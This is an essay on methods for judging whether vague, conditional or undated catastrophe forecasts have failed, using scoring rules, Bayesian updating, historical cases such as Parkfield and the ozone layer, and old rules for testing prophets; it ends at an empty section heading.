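# When a vague or open-ended catastrophe forecast counts as failed

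## What it means for a catastrophe forecast to fail

A catastrophe forecast is a claim that a disaster on the scale of a civilisation or all of humanity will or may happen. Preachers have issued such forecasts about the end of the world, scientists about famine and nuclear war, and artificial intelligence (AI) researchers about the systems they build. Some forecasters fix a date. Others write "soon", give only a probability, or make the disaster conditional on something that has not happened yet. Whether a forecast has failed therefore depends on both what its author claimed and what has happened since.

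People use old forecasts to judge new ones. Someone who believes that every earlier catastrophe forecast was wrong will discount the next one, which is reasonable up to a point. But this reasoning depends on how many forecasts failed, and that number depends on what counts as a failure.

### The four parts of a claim

A claim that someone can judge has up to four parts: an event, a deadline, a probability and a condition. Take an invented warning, which an imaginary climatologist publishes in 2020:

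> If any country starts spraying sulphur into the upper atmosphere to cool the planet, there is a 20 percent chance that famine will kill at least a billion people by the end of 2030.

The event is a famine with at least a billion deaths, the deadline is 31 December 2030, the probability is 20 percent and the condition is the spraying.

Suppose a forecaster had written "disaster will follow" instead of predicting a famine. She could then claim that a bad harvest in one province was the disaster she meant, and a critic could deny that even a famine that killed a hundred million people counted. They would disagree about whether the forecast had failed even if they agreed on every fact.

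Suppose instead that she had left out the deadline. Then she would never have to admit a mistake, even if 2030 and 2130 both ended without the catastrophe. Readers could still ask whether the danger looked greater or smaller than before.

Leaving out the probability can make a warning stronger or weaker, depending on the words used instead. "Famine will kill a billion people" is a flat assertion and the easiest kind to judge, while "Famine may kill a billion people" excludes no outcome. With phrases in between, each reader has to supply a number. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019), in *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments*, describe how the American joint chiefs of staff in 1961 put the Bay of Pigs invasion's chances of success at roughly 30 percent and told President Kennedy that the plan had "a fair chance of success". The general who wrote the report meant "not too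 good", but Kennedy allegedly took it to mean something better.

Without the condition, finally, the warning covers every course the 2020s might take, including one in which nobody sprays anything. A decade with neither spraying nor famine would count against this shortened warning, though it wouldn't test the original. The philosopher Karl Popper drew a related distinction between conditional predictions ("if X takes place, then Y will take place") and unconditional prophecies ("Y will take place"). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains that, in his view, a scientist can reach an unconditional prophecy only by joining a conditional prediction to a statement that the conditions hold. So anyone who reads the climatologist as simply forecasting famine has added a second claim on her behalf, that somebody will spray, and if 2030 arrives without famine, that may count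 against only the added claim.

### What an uneventful deadline can refute

The forecast "A famine will kill a billion people by the end of 2030" can be refuted because it sets a deadline. If 2030 ends and no such famine has occurred, the forecast is false.

"A famine will one day kill a billion people" is what philosophers call an existential statement, because it asserts only that a thing of a certain sort exists at some place or time. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* gives the example "unicorns exist". Failing to see a unicorn in one place doesn't refute this, because there may be one elsewhere. Similarly, one such famine would confirm the forecast, but no finite wait could refute it, because the famine could still come later. Laws of nature are the opposite, because one counterexample can refute them but no amount of searching can prove them. Popper read the conservation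 of energy, for example, as "there is no perpetual motion machine". The reassurance "no famine will ever kill a billion people" is the same kind of statement, so a century without such a famine would not prove it.

Popper thought irrefutable claims lay outside empirical science, but he did not think they were meaningless. An undated warning may well be true. People who call warnings about AI unfalsifiable usually mean that an undated claim cannot be refuted, but this point is narrower than it seems. Such a claim is irrefutable only because it has no time limit. With any limit, even a thousand years, it would be refutable in principle. Also, few undated claims stand alone. Chemists looked in vain for element 72, now called hafnium, until Niels Bohr derived several of its properties from his theory of the atom. "There is an element 72" was irrefutable by itself, but it belonged to a theory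 with other consequences that chemists could check.

Neither outcome would strictly contradict the forecast "There is a 10 percent chance of such a famine by the end of 2030", because it also implies a 90 percent chance of no famine. Even a long run of outcomes never strictly contradicts a probability, since a fair coin can land heads a hundred times in a row. People do abandon a probability when the outcome was too improbable under it, and Popper regarded this as a decision about where "too improbable" begins. A scorer who makes that decision after the deadline can choose the verdict, so Popper's demand that criteria of refutation "have to be laid down beforehand" applies here. If a scorer decides in advance that an outcome with a stated chance of 5 percent or less refutes a forecast, the absence of a famine by the deadline would refute a forecast of 95 percent but not one of 10 percent.

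### Five verdicts

Each judged claim receives one of five verdicts. The examples below use the climatologist's warning with "will" in place of the 20 percent.

| Verdict | When it applies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fulfilled | The event happened by the deadline, and any condition held | Spraying starts in 2024; a famine kills 1.2 billion people in 2029 |
| Failed | The deadline passed without the event, although any condition held | Spraying starts in 2024; 2030 ends with no such famine |
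| Open | The deadline has not passed and the event has not happened | Spraying starts in 2024; it is now 2028 and there is no such famine |
| Void | A stated condition did not hold, so nothing tested the claim | Nobody sprays before 2031 |
| Unscorable | No defensible reading fixes what would count against the claim | "Meddling with the sky may end badly" |

The number of forecasts counted as failed can depend heavily on which verdicts are allowed. Suppose a sceptic collects forty old warnings of disasters, none of which has happened. Twelve had deadlines that passed with every condition met. Ten have deadlines still to come, eight depended on a condition that never held, and ten are too vague to rule out any outcome. The sceptic may report forty failures, but only the first twelve warnings have failed.

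Forecasts of human extinction distort a tally further, because nobody would be left to record one that came true. However good the forecasters were, the tally could never include a success. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) addresses a version of this problem in the fossil record, which arises because observers can only exist in a history that their ancestors survived.

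### Putting numbers on an outcome

The hazard rate is the chance that the event happens in the next period, given that it has not happened yet. At a hazard rate of 2 percent a year, people who reach January without the disaster face a 2 percent chance of it before the following January. The survival probability is the chance, according to the claim, that the event has not happened by a given time. At 2 percent a year, it is 82 percent after a decade (0.98 to the tenth power) and 13 percent after a century. Conversely, a 20 percent chance over ten years, spread evenly, is a hazard rate of about 2.2 percent a year.

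Snyder-Beattie and his co-authors use the continuous form of the same calculation, in which the probability of surviving *t* years at a constant rate *μ* is *e*<sup>−*μt*</sup>. *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. If the extinction rate from natural causes had been 1 in 14,000 a year, the chance of lasting that long would have been about one in a million, so they conclude that the true rate is almost certainly lower. They add that our long survival gives no similar guarantee against dangers our ancestors never faced, such as nuclear war.

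The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the observed outcome is under one claim than under its rival. Suppose the climatologist puts the chance of famine at 20 percent, a sceptic puts it at 2 percent, and the spraying goes ahead. A 2030 without a famine has a probability of 80 percent on her figure and 98 percent on his, so it would favour him by about 1.2 to 1, which is almost no evidence. A famine would favour her by 10 to 1. If she had said 95 percent, a 2030 without a famine would favour him by almost 20 to 1.

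The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so a lower score is better. The climatologist's 20 percent forecast scores 0.2² = 0.04 if nothing happens and 0.8² = 0.64 if the famine comes. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, devised the score for the United States Weather Bureau, where forecasters had been adjusting their forecasts to suit the existing scoring system. His score removes that incentive. If the climatologist believes the probability is 20 percent and says so, her expected score is 0.16. It rises to 0.20 if she rounds down to zero and to 0.25 if she says 50 percent.

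Anyone checking another person's scores needs to know which version of the formula they used. Brier's version adds the squared differences for the event and for its absence, so its scores run from 0 to 2 and are double the figures above. The two versions are easy to mix up. Mellers and colleagues, for example, score a forecast that gave Bashar al-Assad a 40 percent chance of losing the Syrian presidency. They print the two-part formula, which gives 0.32 if he stays and 0.72 if he goes, but they report 0.16 and 0.36, which are the one-part scores.

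### The claim, the forecaster and the theory

When a forecast's date passes without the predicted catastrophe, the claim has failed. Critics tend to announce that the forecaster is also discredited and the whole idea refuted, but those are separate conclusions that need separate evidence. An earthquake forecast, though far below the scale of a catastrophe, illustrates the difference.

In 1985 the seismologists Bakun and Lindh forecast a moderate earthquake at Parkfield, California, between 1985 and 1993. The US Geological Survey describes the forecast as unusual for its precision and its 95 percent confidence. The window closed without a significant earthquake anywhere near Parkfield, so the claim itself failed. A magnitude 6 earthquake struck there on 28 September 2004, and Bakun, Aagaard and colleagues (2005) describe in *Implications for prediction and hazard assessment from the 2004 Parkfield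 earthquake* how the right instruments were already in place. Jackson and Kagan (2006) argue in *The 2004 Parkfield Earthquake, the 1985 Prediction, and Characteristic Earthquakes* that this was not a late success, because the earthquake differed in character from the one forecast and was to be expected under a simple baseline hypothesis. They also find the forecast, despite its reputation for precision, too vague in several important respects to qualify as an earthquake prediction.

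A forecaster's credibility is a matter of degree. Someone whose 95 percent forecasts come true 95 percent of the time misses one in twenty, while someone who says 95 percent but is right only 60 percent of the time misses eight in twenty. A miss is therefore eight times as likely if the forecaster is of the second kind. That is real evidence against a forecaster, but a good record elsewhere may outweigh it. Longer records can be evidence of skill. In the forecasting tournaments that Mellers and colleagues describe, thousands of volunteers put probabilities on more than 500 events, and the top 2 percent of forecasters in one year stayed highly accurate in the years that followed. Few people who forecast catastrophes leave a record nearly that long.

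The Parkfield date rested on the theory that earthquakes there recur at fairly regular intervals. Savage (1993), in *The Parkfield prediction fallacy*, attacked that theory on grounds that had little to do with the missed date. The forecast extrapolated from five of the six earthquakes between 1857 and 1966 and left out the 1934 earthquake, which did not fit the pattern. In his view, even if an earthquake came soon, it would not rescue the theory, because less contrived hypotheses would explain it better. The lack of an earthquake in the forecast window also gave no reason to doubt the much broader theory that the San Andreas fault produces earthquakes.

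A theory can survive a failed claim because hardly any claim follows from a theory alone. The forecaster also needs auxiliary assumptions, and the failure does not show which of them was wrong. Dorling (1982), in *Further Illustrations of the Bayesian Solution of Duhem's Problem*, calculates the effect of such a failure in a case from nineteenth-century astronomy. Once John Couch Adams had corrected an error by Laplace, Newton's theory no longer accounted for the observed speeding-up of the Moon, assuming that tidal friction and similar effects were too small to matter. Dorling supposes that an astronomer of the time gave the theory a probability of 0.9 and the assumption 0.6. He estimates that only about 2 percent of the astronomer's belief in rival theories went to theories that would produce such an effect. The odds on Newton's theory are then multiplied by 100/103, and its probability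 falls from 0.9 to 0.897. The odds on the assumption fall 500-fold, which leaves its probability at about 0.003. The result is similar even if the assumption starts as the more probable of the two. With the theory at 0.6 and the assumption at 0.9, they end at 0.56 and 0.067.

Newton's theory lost little credibility when it failed to explain the Moon's motion, because rival theories could not explain it either. Dorling contrasts this with Marx's forecast that workers' living standards would decline under capitalism. Rival theories had made a rise almost certain, so Marx's theory lost a lot of credibility when living standards rose.

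Catastrophe forecasts resemble the Marx case in this respect, because if the obvious rival view is right and no disaster is coming, the deadline will almost certainly pass without one. How much a missed deadline counts against a theory of disaster then depends on how strongly the theory implied the date. Suppose that, after the climatologist's flat warning, spraying began in 2024 and no mass famine had come by the end of 2030. Her dated claim has failed, but the damage to her theory that spraying leads sooner or later to mass famine can be small or large. Suppose a reader was 90 percent confident in that theory. If he thought that, given the theory, the famine had only a 10 percent chance of coming by 2030, his confidence falls to 89 percent. If he thought the chance was 60 percent, his confidence falls to 78 percent, and if he thought it was 99 percent, so that the date all but followed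 from the theory, his confidence falls to 8 percent.

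## Writing the claim down: source, event and condition

A scorer should write the claim down before checking what happened, because knowing the outcome tends to affect how people interpret the words. A vague warning of "hunger" looks like a successful forecast of famine after a bad decade and a failed one after a good decade. The scorer usually already knows the outcome of an old claim, so it helps to have a colleague who doesn't know it decide what the text meant.

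### Finding the original words

The version of a warning that people repeat often differs from the one its author published. For example, a newspaper might have reported the imaginary climatologist's warning in 2020, and an opponent might have put it on a list of failed forecasts in 2031.

| | Her words | The headline | The opponent's list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event | A famine kills at least a billion people | "A billion to starve" | "The end of the world" |
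| Deadline | End of 2030 | 2030 | 2030 |
| Probability | 20 percent | None given, so it reads as certain | Certain |
| Condition | A country starts spraying sulphur | None | None |

The claim on the opponent's list has failed, but the climatologist never made it. The headline's claim has also failed, and a scorer may count that against the newspaper. The climatologist's own claim is void if nobody sprayed.

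Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, collects predictions by public figures under rules that also suit recording catastrophe forecasts. Each entry gives the source and the date. The public figure must have made the prediction personally, so a statement by a spokesperson or campaign manager doesn't qualify. If several news reports repeat a prediction from a single source, Metaculus prefers the original source.

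A scorer should also copy the text around the claim, because the condition or the probability often appears a paragraph away from the alarming line. If the speaker repeated the warning in different words, each version is a separate claim with its own date. A claim that survives only in an opponent's paraphrase should not count against the speaker.

### Could a clairvoyant answer?

The psychologist Philip Tetlock helped run the forecasting tournaments that Mellers and colleagues describe. In *Edge Master Class 2015*, Tetlock (2015) explains a test that the tournament questions had to pass. A question passes if a clairvoyant who sees the future perfectly could answer yes or no without asking what it meant. At the same meeting, the roboticist Rodney Brooks complained that people kept asking him in what year computers would match human intelligence. He refused to answer because he thought the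 question was ill-formed, and Tetlock agreed that it would fail the test.

In most of the futures one can imagine, a clairvoyant could not say whether "Society will collapse by 2050" had come true without asking what counts as collapse. She might see a country in 2050 whose government has lost half its territory and whose trade has fallen by a third, but where most people still go to work. Metaculus gives "When will the United States collapse?" as an example of a poor question and suggests asking instead what score the country will get in the 2050 edition of a report on political freedom. Anyone can check that score, but a dictatorship with full shops and running trains would score badly without having collapsed.

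Replacing the vague word with several precise claims is safer. For "Will the US decline as a world power?", Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines* propose separate questions on whether the country will lose first place in economic output, whether the dollar will stop being the main reserve currency and whether public debt will pass 200 percent of output. A scorer could split "collapse" into a death toll, a fall in output and the loss of central government, and then report which happened. She has to choose the parts before she looks at the outcome.

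"The end of civilisation" is vague too, but a scorer can often still judge the forecast, because a claim only has to be clear about the outcome that actually occurred. The clairvoyant would hesitate over a nuclear war that killed half of humanity and left Argentina and New Zealand with working governments. But if 2050 had busy cities and functioning states on every inhabited continent, she would say that civilisation had not ended, whatever the speaker meant by the phrase. For the same reason, a scorer can call "civilisation will end by 2000" a failure without defining civilisation.

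"Something seriously dangerous will happen" has the opposite fault, because hardly any future would count against it. Every decade has a chemical leak, a near miss with a nuclear weapon or a new disease. Danger can also arise without hurting anybody, so even a decade with no deaths would not prove the forecast wrong. Metaculus warns its question writers about questions with no clear way to resolve as "no", since these can realistically end only in a "yes" or in no verdict. The claim cannot be scored unless the speaker gave examples of what she had in mind.

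### Setting the threshold

Even when everyone agrees on the kind of event, the verdict can depend on how large it has to be. Suppose somebody warned in 2010 that a pandemic would cause "a global catastrophe" by the end of 2025. Governments reported about seven million deaths from Covid-19, and estimates that include uncounted deaths range from about 15 million to nearly 30 million. The warning came true if a catastrophe requires one million deaths, but failed if it requires 100 million. If it requires ten million, the verdict depends on which count the scorer uses, so the scorer has to name the source as well as the threshold.

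A claim with a low threshold is easy to fulfil, so its success is only weak evidence for the forecaster's view. Pandemic influenza killed around a million people in 1957 and again in 1968, so someone who expected nothing unusual might still have given a 60 percent chance of another million deaths in fifteen years. A forecaster who said 95 percent would have given those deaths only about 1.6 times that probability. If the threshold is very high, the claim fails easily, and we learn little about smaller disasters when it does. A forecaster who rightly thought the world was unprepared for a pandemic would still have failed if she had set the threshold at 100 million deaths.

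The threshold for what counts as a catastrophe should come from the speaker. She may have given a number, compared the disaster with a known one ("worse than 1918") or described consequences that imply a size. If her text allows a range, the scorer can judge the claim at both ends and give a verdict only if the two results agree. The same threshold applies to opponents who said no catastrophe was coming, so seven million deaths can't refute their claim if that is too few to confirm hers.

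### What tournaments do with ambiguous questions

People who run forecasting tournaments settle the source, event and condition before anyone makes a forecast. *Forecast-Dojo* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines a question as an event, its resolution criteria (the rules for deciding the answer) and a fixed set of outcomes, only one of which can occur. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) generates many of its questions from templates and public datasets. One is whether the number of protests in Niger will rise by at least 10 percent by a given date, according to a database of conflicts. Because such databases change as new reports come in, *ForecastBench* settles these questions by the latest available figures. A scorer who relies on a death toll likewise has to decide whether later revisions can change her verdict.

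Metaculus asks question writers to define their terms, decide borderline cases in advance and name a substitute in case the chosen source stops publishing. It compares the resolution criteria to a legal contract, and they take precedence if they conflict with the background text. For its most important questions, Metaculus names a person or group beforehand to judge the outcome.

Some questions still can't be resolved either way. Since April 2023, Metaculus has resolved a question as "ambiguous" when nobody can establish what happened, and "annulled" it when the facts are clear but the question did not provide for them. Forecasters get no score in either case. Annulment covers both faulty wording ("unscorable" in this report's terminology) and an unmet condition ("void"). Uncertainty about the facts is rare with catastrophes. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for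 AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) points out that it is hard to confirm that some obscure bureaucratic step was never taken, but that we would have heard of a sufficiently prominent event if it had happened.

Bosse and colleagues also show how often careful drafting fails. They had AI agents write 14,073 questions and kept only those that other agents gave the highest of four grades for clarity. After removing duplicates, they had 1,499. An expert checked a random 100 of these and found three that needed annulling because the named source had not supplied the data, in one case due to a US government shutdown. From this, Bosse and colleagues estimate an annulment rate of about 4 percent, compared with about 8 percent for Metaculus over its history.

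Roughly one Metaculus question in twelve ends without an answer, even though its writer wanted it to be checkable and moderators reviewed it. Most people who warn of catastrophe don't aim to make their warnings checkable, and no moderators review them. At the Metaculus rate, about three warnings in a list of forty old ones would have no verdict, and the true number is probably much higher.

### Old rules for prophets

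Many warnings predict disaster "unless we act", and some warnings about AI predict it "if anyone builds it". If people do act, or nobody builds it, the condition is not met and the claim is void. This is fair to an author whose warning worked, but it also gives an excuse to anyone whose predicted disaster did not happen. Religious writers faced this problem long ago, and their rules for handling it deserve serious consideration.

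Moses gives the strictest test in Deuteronomy 18:21–22. If a prophet speaks in God's name and what he predicts does not happen, the message was not God's. A single miss is enough to fail this test, which is reasonable for a speaker who claims an infallible source, but the test makes no allowance for conditions.

Under the strict rule, Jonah would be a false prophet, even though in the story God had sent him. He tells the city of Nineveh, "Yet forty days, and Nineveh shall be overthrown!" The people repent, God relents and the city survives. Jonah's message has an event and a deadline but no condition, and the king of Nineveh can only hope that repentance will help. Jonah then complains that he had expected all along that God would relent, so he knew of a condition and did not announce it.

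In Jeremiah 18:7–10, God states the condition as a general policy. He will call off a threatened disaster if the nation turns from evil, and withhold a promised good if the nation does evil. Reading this policy into every prophecy clears Jonah of false prophecy, but it also means that no prophecy can count against any prophet, because his defenders can always say that the people changed.

The twelfth-century jurist and philosopher Maimonides excused prophets for failed threats but not for failed promises. In his code of law, which Fordham University hosts in translation, he rules that an unfulfilled prophecy of death, famine or war does not discredit a prophet, since God is merciful and the people may have repented or won a delay, but that an unfulfilled prophecy of good does, because God never revokes a good decree. Maimonides also asked why promises should not depend on behaviour too. According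 to the notes to *Yesodei haTorah Chapter 10*, he answered that God may withhold a good that he promised to one person in private but never one that a prophet has proclaimed in public. Otherwise a prophet could always blame the people's unworthiness, and nobody could test him.

Maimonides kept promises unconditional so that some prophecies could still be tested, and he accepted that only prophecies of good can then prove a prophet genuine. A modern forecaster who appeals to Jonah should accept the same limit. If the deadline is equally likely to pass without a disaster whether or not her theory is right, then a disaster is also equally likely either way, and she cannot claim credit when one comes.

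When Maimonides allowed a test of a prophet, he required the prophet to pass many times, and an error in even a small detail was enough to expose him as false. In a story from the Jerusalem Talmud, retold in the notes, Jeremiah foretells that his rival Hananiah will die before the year is out. Hananiah dies on the last day of the year, but he has told his sons to hide his death until the next day so that Jeremiah will seem wrong. The trick would have been pointless under Maimonides' ruling, because a forecast of death is a prophecy of doom, and the failure of such a prophecy does not discredit the prophet.

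His ruling does not fully apply to secular forecasts because it depends on a judge who notices that people have changed and calls off the punishment. Famines and epidemics have no such judge, so someone who says that a disaster did not happen because "we acted" has to explain how the action stopped it. A scorer also cannot treat every reassurance as unconditional, since an engineer who says that a dam will hold may mean that it will hold if the owners maintain it.

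### When a warning prevents the disaster

The sociologist Robert K. Merton gave a secular account of Jonah's problem in 1936. University Discoveries' *The Law of Unintended Consequences* lists self-defeating predictions among the five causes he found for the unintended results of deliberate action. His example was Marx's forecast of growing misery among workers. Merton argued that socialist agitation had encouraged workers to form unions, which then slowed the decline Marx had predicted. If so, rising living standards are weaker evidence against Marx's theory than Dorling's calculation suggests. But the forecast itself is void only if Marx had made it conditional on workers failing to organise.

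Tetlock describes the same difficulty in intelligence work. An analyst reports that an event is probable, and the Defense Department responds to the report by making the event less probable. His remedy is to ask for a separate forecast for each course of action. On Metaculus, forecasters can give two probabilities for an event, one if something else happens first and one if it does not. Once it is clear which case occurred, Metaculus scores the forecast for that case and annuls the other.

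"Void" is the right verdict after real action because the absence of disaster is then almost no evidence about who was right. Suppose a forecaster gives disaster a 90 percent chance if governments do nothing and 5 percent if they act, while a sceptic says 1 percent either way. If governments do nothing and no disaster comes, that outcome was almost 10 times as likely under the sceptic's forecast as under the forecaster's (0.99 against 0.10). If they act and no disaster comes, it was only 1.04 times as likely (0.99 against 0.95).

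To call a claim void because people acted, a scorer has to show that the speaker stated the condition beforehand, that people took the action, and that it was large enough to matter. Suppose an epidemiologist warned in 1990 that influenza would kill a billion people by 2010 unless governments vaccinated 80 percent of humanity. Her claim is void if they reached 80 percent. If they vaccinated only 5 percent and influenza did not kill a billion people, the claim has failed, because her condition for disaster was met.

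If she had written only "unless governments act", the scorer should look for the measures she was calling for at the time and use those as the condition. If she never named any, the claim has failed if governments did nothing, but it is unscorable if they did something, because it doesn't specify how much action was enough. If she stated no condition at all, the claim has failed even if vaccination did prevent the epidemic. The scorer can note that her theory may still be sound, but an excuse she first offers after 2010 doesn't change the verdict.

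It is hardest to show that the action was large enough because, as Tetlock puts it, "history doesn't offer control groups". People imagine whatever alternative suits them. He mentions defenders of the Iraq War who, after most people had given up on the war, argued that things would have been even worse under Saddam Hussein. The scorer therefore needs evidence, beyond the fact that no catastrophe happened, that the danger was real and that the action reduced it.

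Such evidence exists for the ozone layer, although most warnings about it did not predict the end of civilisation. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators, would release chlorine high in the atmosphere and destroy the ozone that shields life from ultraviolet radiation. Their projection was conditional from the start, because it assumed that industry would go on releasing the gases. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987 and later tightened it, and world production of CFCs fell by well over 90 percent.

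Some of the damage occurred before the treaty could prevent it. In 1985 British scientists reported a deep seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica, and later measurements tied the loss to chlorine. The claim that CFCs would destroy ozone was therefore fulfilled. The treaty prevented the much larger loss that would have followed from continued growth. In 2009 a team led by Paul Newman of NASA simulated a world in which CFC production kept growing by 3 percent a year, and found that two-thirds of the ozone layer would be gone by 2065. Sceptics can object that industry might have switched to other gases without a treaty. But the case for calling the larger warning void does not rest only on the absence of a disaster, because the chemistry in the simulation had already been observed over Antarctica.

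Some warnings about ozone would still fail despite the same treaty. Suppose someone had said in 1974 that ozone loss would wipe out humanity by 2000 unless governments banned CFCs. Production stayed high until the late 1980s, and CFCs remain in the air for decades, so most of what industry had released was still there in 2000. The claim would have failed because the ban came too late to have prevented a disaster by that date.

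## Claims with no date

If the same speaker had warned in 1974 that ozone loss would one day wipe out humanity, without naming the year 2000, humanity's survival past any given year could not have proved him wrong. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) make this criticism of warnings about AI in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, but warnings of famine or war can lack a date too.

A scorer can leave an undated claim out of the tally, impose a default time limit, infer a limit from the speaker's urgency or proposed remedy, or treat the claim as a hazard rate and count each year without the catastrophe slightly against it.

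### Leaving the claim out

*Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018) excluded undated claims. The study covered 16 documents published between 1964 and 2000, including *The Limits to Growth*. A forecast qualified only if it had a clear time frame of at least ten years, was old enough to check, had an identifiable method and used specific enough language. The team extracted 769 forecasts and dropped eight because they were causal claims or used vague terms such as "perhaps".

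Leaving undated claims out of the tally avoids inventing a deadline, but it rewards vagueness. Suppose one preacher announces ten dates for the end of the world and misses all of them, while another says ten times that the end will come, without giving a date. The first has ten failures and the second has none, although the second knew no more than the first. A tally should therefore state how many claims it left out and who made them.

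A scorer can also abuse the rule by applying it after she knows the outcome. If she leaves out undated warnings while they remain unfulfilled but counts them once the disaster happens, their success rate will be 100 percent because none can ever count as a failure. She has to exclude the same claims whether or not the disaster happens.

A scorer can keep some claims that have no date. Muehlhauser (2019) notes in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* that a scorer can still judge a vaguely worded forecast if every reasonable reading gives the same verdict. The same rule works for missing dates. "The comet now approaching will destroy all life" names no year, but on every reasonable reading its deadline has passed once the comet has gone.

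### Imposing a default limit

A scorer who wants to include every warning can give each undated claim a 30-year deadline. This rule is easy to apply, and forecasters can't escape judgement by leaving out the date.

The number of failures then depends mostly on the default limit. Suppose a collector has forty undated warnings, one from every second year between 1946 and 2024, and none had come true by the end of 2025. With a limit of 10 years, 35 have failed. A limit of 30 years gives 25 failures, 75 years gives three, and 100 years gives none. Anyone who sees the list before choosing the limit can get almost any result. A single default also treats very different dangers alike, since thirty years is a long wait for a war predicted during a border crisis but a very short one for an asteroid.

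The remedy for the first problem is to set the rule beforehand, as Mullins did for early and late events. Mullins allowed an error of 30 percent of the forecast's length in either direction, so a forecast made in 1990 for the year 2000 succeeded if the event came between 1997 and 2003. An undated claim has no length, so the scorer has to base a default time limit on something else, such as the kind of danger, and should publish it before looking at the claims. Since the speaker never accepted that limit, the entry should read "failed under a 30-year default", and the tally should show how the total changes under a shorter and a longer limit.

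### Inferring a limit from urgency or remedy

Some speakers reveal a time limit without stating one. Phrases such as "soon" give a rough date and need different rules. A man who says only that famine is coming, but tells his followers to fill their cellars with tinned food, expects the famine before the food spoils. If the food has been inedible for decades and no famine has come, his claim has failed on the reading that his advice supports. Unlike a default limit, this one is based on evidence of what the speaker meant. Inferring a limit also keeps people from causing the alarm of a near date without the risk of being proved wrong.

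An urgent tone is much weaker evidence of when a forecaster expects a disaster than practical advice is, because people can reasonably demand immediate action against a distant or improbable danger. If a flood would cost 100 times as much as the sea wall that would stop it, the wall is worth building at any chance above 1 percent. An engineer who demands a wall this year may therefore still think the flood probably won't come in her lifetime. One useful test is whether the proposed remedy would still make sense if the disaster came a hundred years later. Tinned food would be useless by then, so advice to stockpile it suggests an earlier date than advice to build a sea wall or sign a treaty, which might still work if maintained.

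The deadline for action may also differ from the date of the disaster. "We have ten years to stop this" means that acting after ten years will be too late. The disaster itself may follow decades later, so ten years without one do not refute the claim.

When a deadline has to be inferred, opponents can read every alarmed sentence as a prediction of imminent catastrophe, and defenders can dismiss every sign of a deadline as ordinary prudence. The scorer can limit both kinds of misreading, as with an unclear threshold, by judging the claim at the shortest and the longest deadline that the original text supports.

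### Letting quiet years count

If she reads the claim as a hazard rate, the scorer doesn't have to choose a moment at which it fails. She multiplies her odds on the claim by the likelihood ratio of the quiet years:

> odds after *t* quiet years = odds at the start × P(no event by *t*, given the claim) ÷ P(no event by *t*, given the rival)

The numerator of the likelihood ratio is the claim's survival probability, *S*(*t*). If the rival view is that no catastrophe will ever come, quiet years are certain under that view, so the denominator is 1 and the ratio is *S*(*t*). A reader who started with even odds then has a confidence of *S*(*t*) ÷ (1 + *S*(*t*)) in the claim.

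Suppose a forecaster thinks that the hazard is the same every year and that the disaster has an even chance of coming within 20 years. The probability of no disaster then halves every 20 years, so after 30 years it is 0.5<sup>1.5</sup> = 0.35. If those 30 years pass quietly, the reader's confidence in the forecast falls from 50 percent to 0.35 ÷ 1.35, or 26 percent. If the forecaster instead gives the disaster an even chance of coming within 200 years, the probability of 30 quiet years is 0.90, and the reader is still 47 percent confident after them.

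The hazard may also rise, as it does for a dam that weakens with age. One formula for a rising hazard with a median wait of 20 years is *S*(*t*) = exp(−ln 2 × (*t*/20)³). The table shows the reader's confidence in each of the three claims.

| Quiet years | Constant hazard, 20-year median | Constant hazard, 200-year median | Rising hazard, 20-year median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 41% | 49% | 48% |
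| 20 | 33% | 48% | 33% |
| 30 | 26% | 47% | 9% |
| 40 | 20% | 47% | 0.4% |

If a claim implies that the hazard rises over time, ten years without a catastrophe are almost no evidence against it, because it implied that the early years would be safe. Thirty years without one are much stronger evidence against it than against a claim that implies a constant hazard with the same median.

The rival claim can allow for a small risk of catastrophe. A sceptic who puts it at 0.1 percent a year gives a 97 percent chance of 30 years without a catastrophe. Using 97 percent instead of 100 percent in the calculation leaves the reader 27 percent confident in the first claim instead of 26 percent.

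The method is weak because it needs a rate, and few people who omit a date supply one. If the speaker said when the disaster would become more likely than not, the scorer can use that. Otherwise a defender can always choose a lower rate. If the median time to disaster is 2,000 years, 30 quiet years lower a reader's confidence in the forecast only from 50 percent to 49.7 percent. But the same median puts the chance of disaster in any given decade at about a third of one percent, so someone who adopts it to save an old warning can't also use the warning to argue that the danger is close.

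If the scorer doesn't know which rate the speaker had in mind, she can assign probabilities to several rates and update them as years pass without a disaster. Suppose she gives 50 percent to "never", 25 percent to a median wait of 20 years and 25 percent to a median wait of 200 years, with constant hazards. After 30 years without a disaster, these become 61, 11 and 28 percent. Her probability that disaster will ever come has fallen from 50 to 39 percent, and most of that 39 percent is now on the 200-year median.

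A person can reasonably lose confidence in a warning while growing more worried about the near future. Falk, Lipson and Konold (1994), in *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search*, explain this with a letter that is 80 percent likely to be in a desk, and equally likely to be in any of its eight drawers. After four empty drawers, the chance that the letter is in the desk has fallen to 67 percent, but the chance that it is in the next drawer has risen from 10 to 17 percent. After seven, both chances are 33 percent. When they gave such problems, including one about waiting for a late bus, to 61 students, only 12 saw that the overall chance falls while the immediate chance rises. None of the students who were asked for figures got all three right.

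Unlike a desk, which has a last drawer, an undated claim has no last year. If the hazard is constant, the chance of disaster in the coming year falls as belief in the claim falls. For the reader in the first column of the table, it drops from 1.7 percent at the start to 0.9 percent after 30 quiet years. With the rising hazard, it is 1.4 percent after 10 years, 3.5 percent after 20 and 1.9 percent after 30. During the second decade, then, the reader should become less confident in the warning but more worried about the coming year.

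A claim at 9 percent has become hard to believe, but it hasn't failed the way a dated claim fails. In a tally, an undated claim is unscorable unless the speaker's own words or remedy set a time limit. The scorer can print the percentages next to "unscorable", along with the hazard she assumed.

### Credit when the disaster comes

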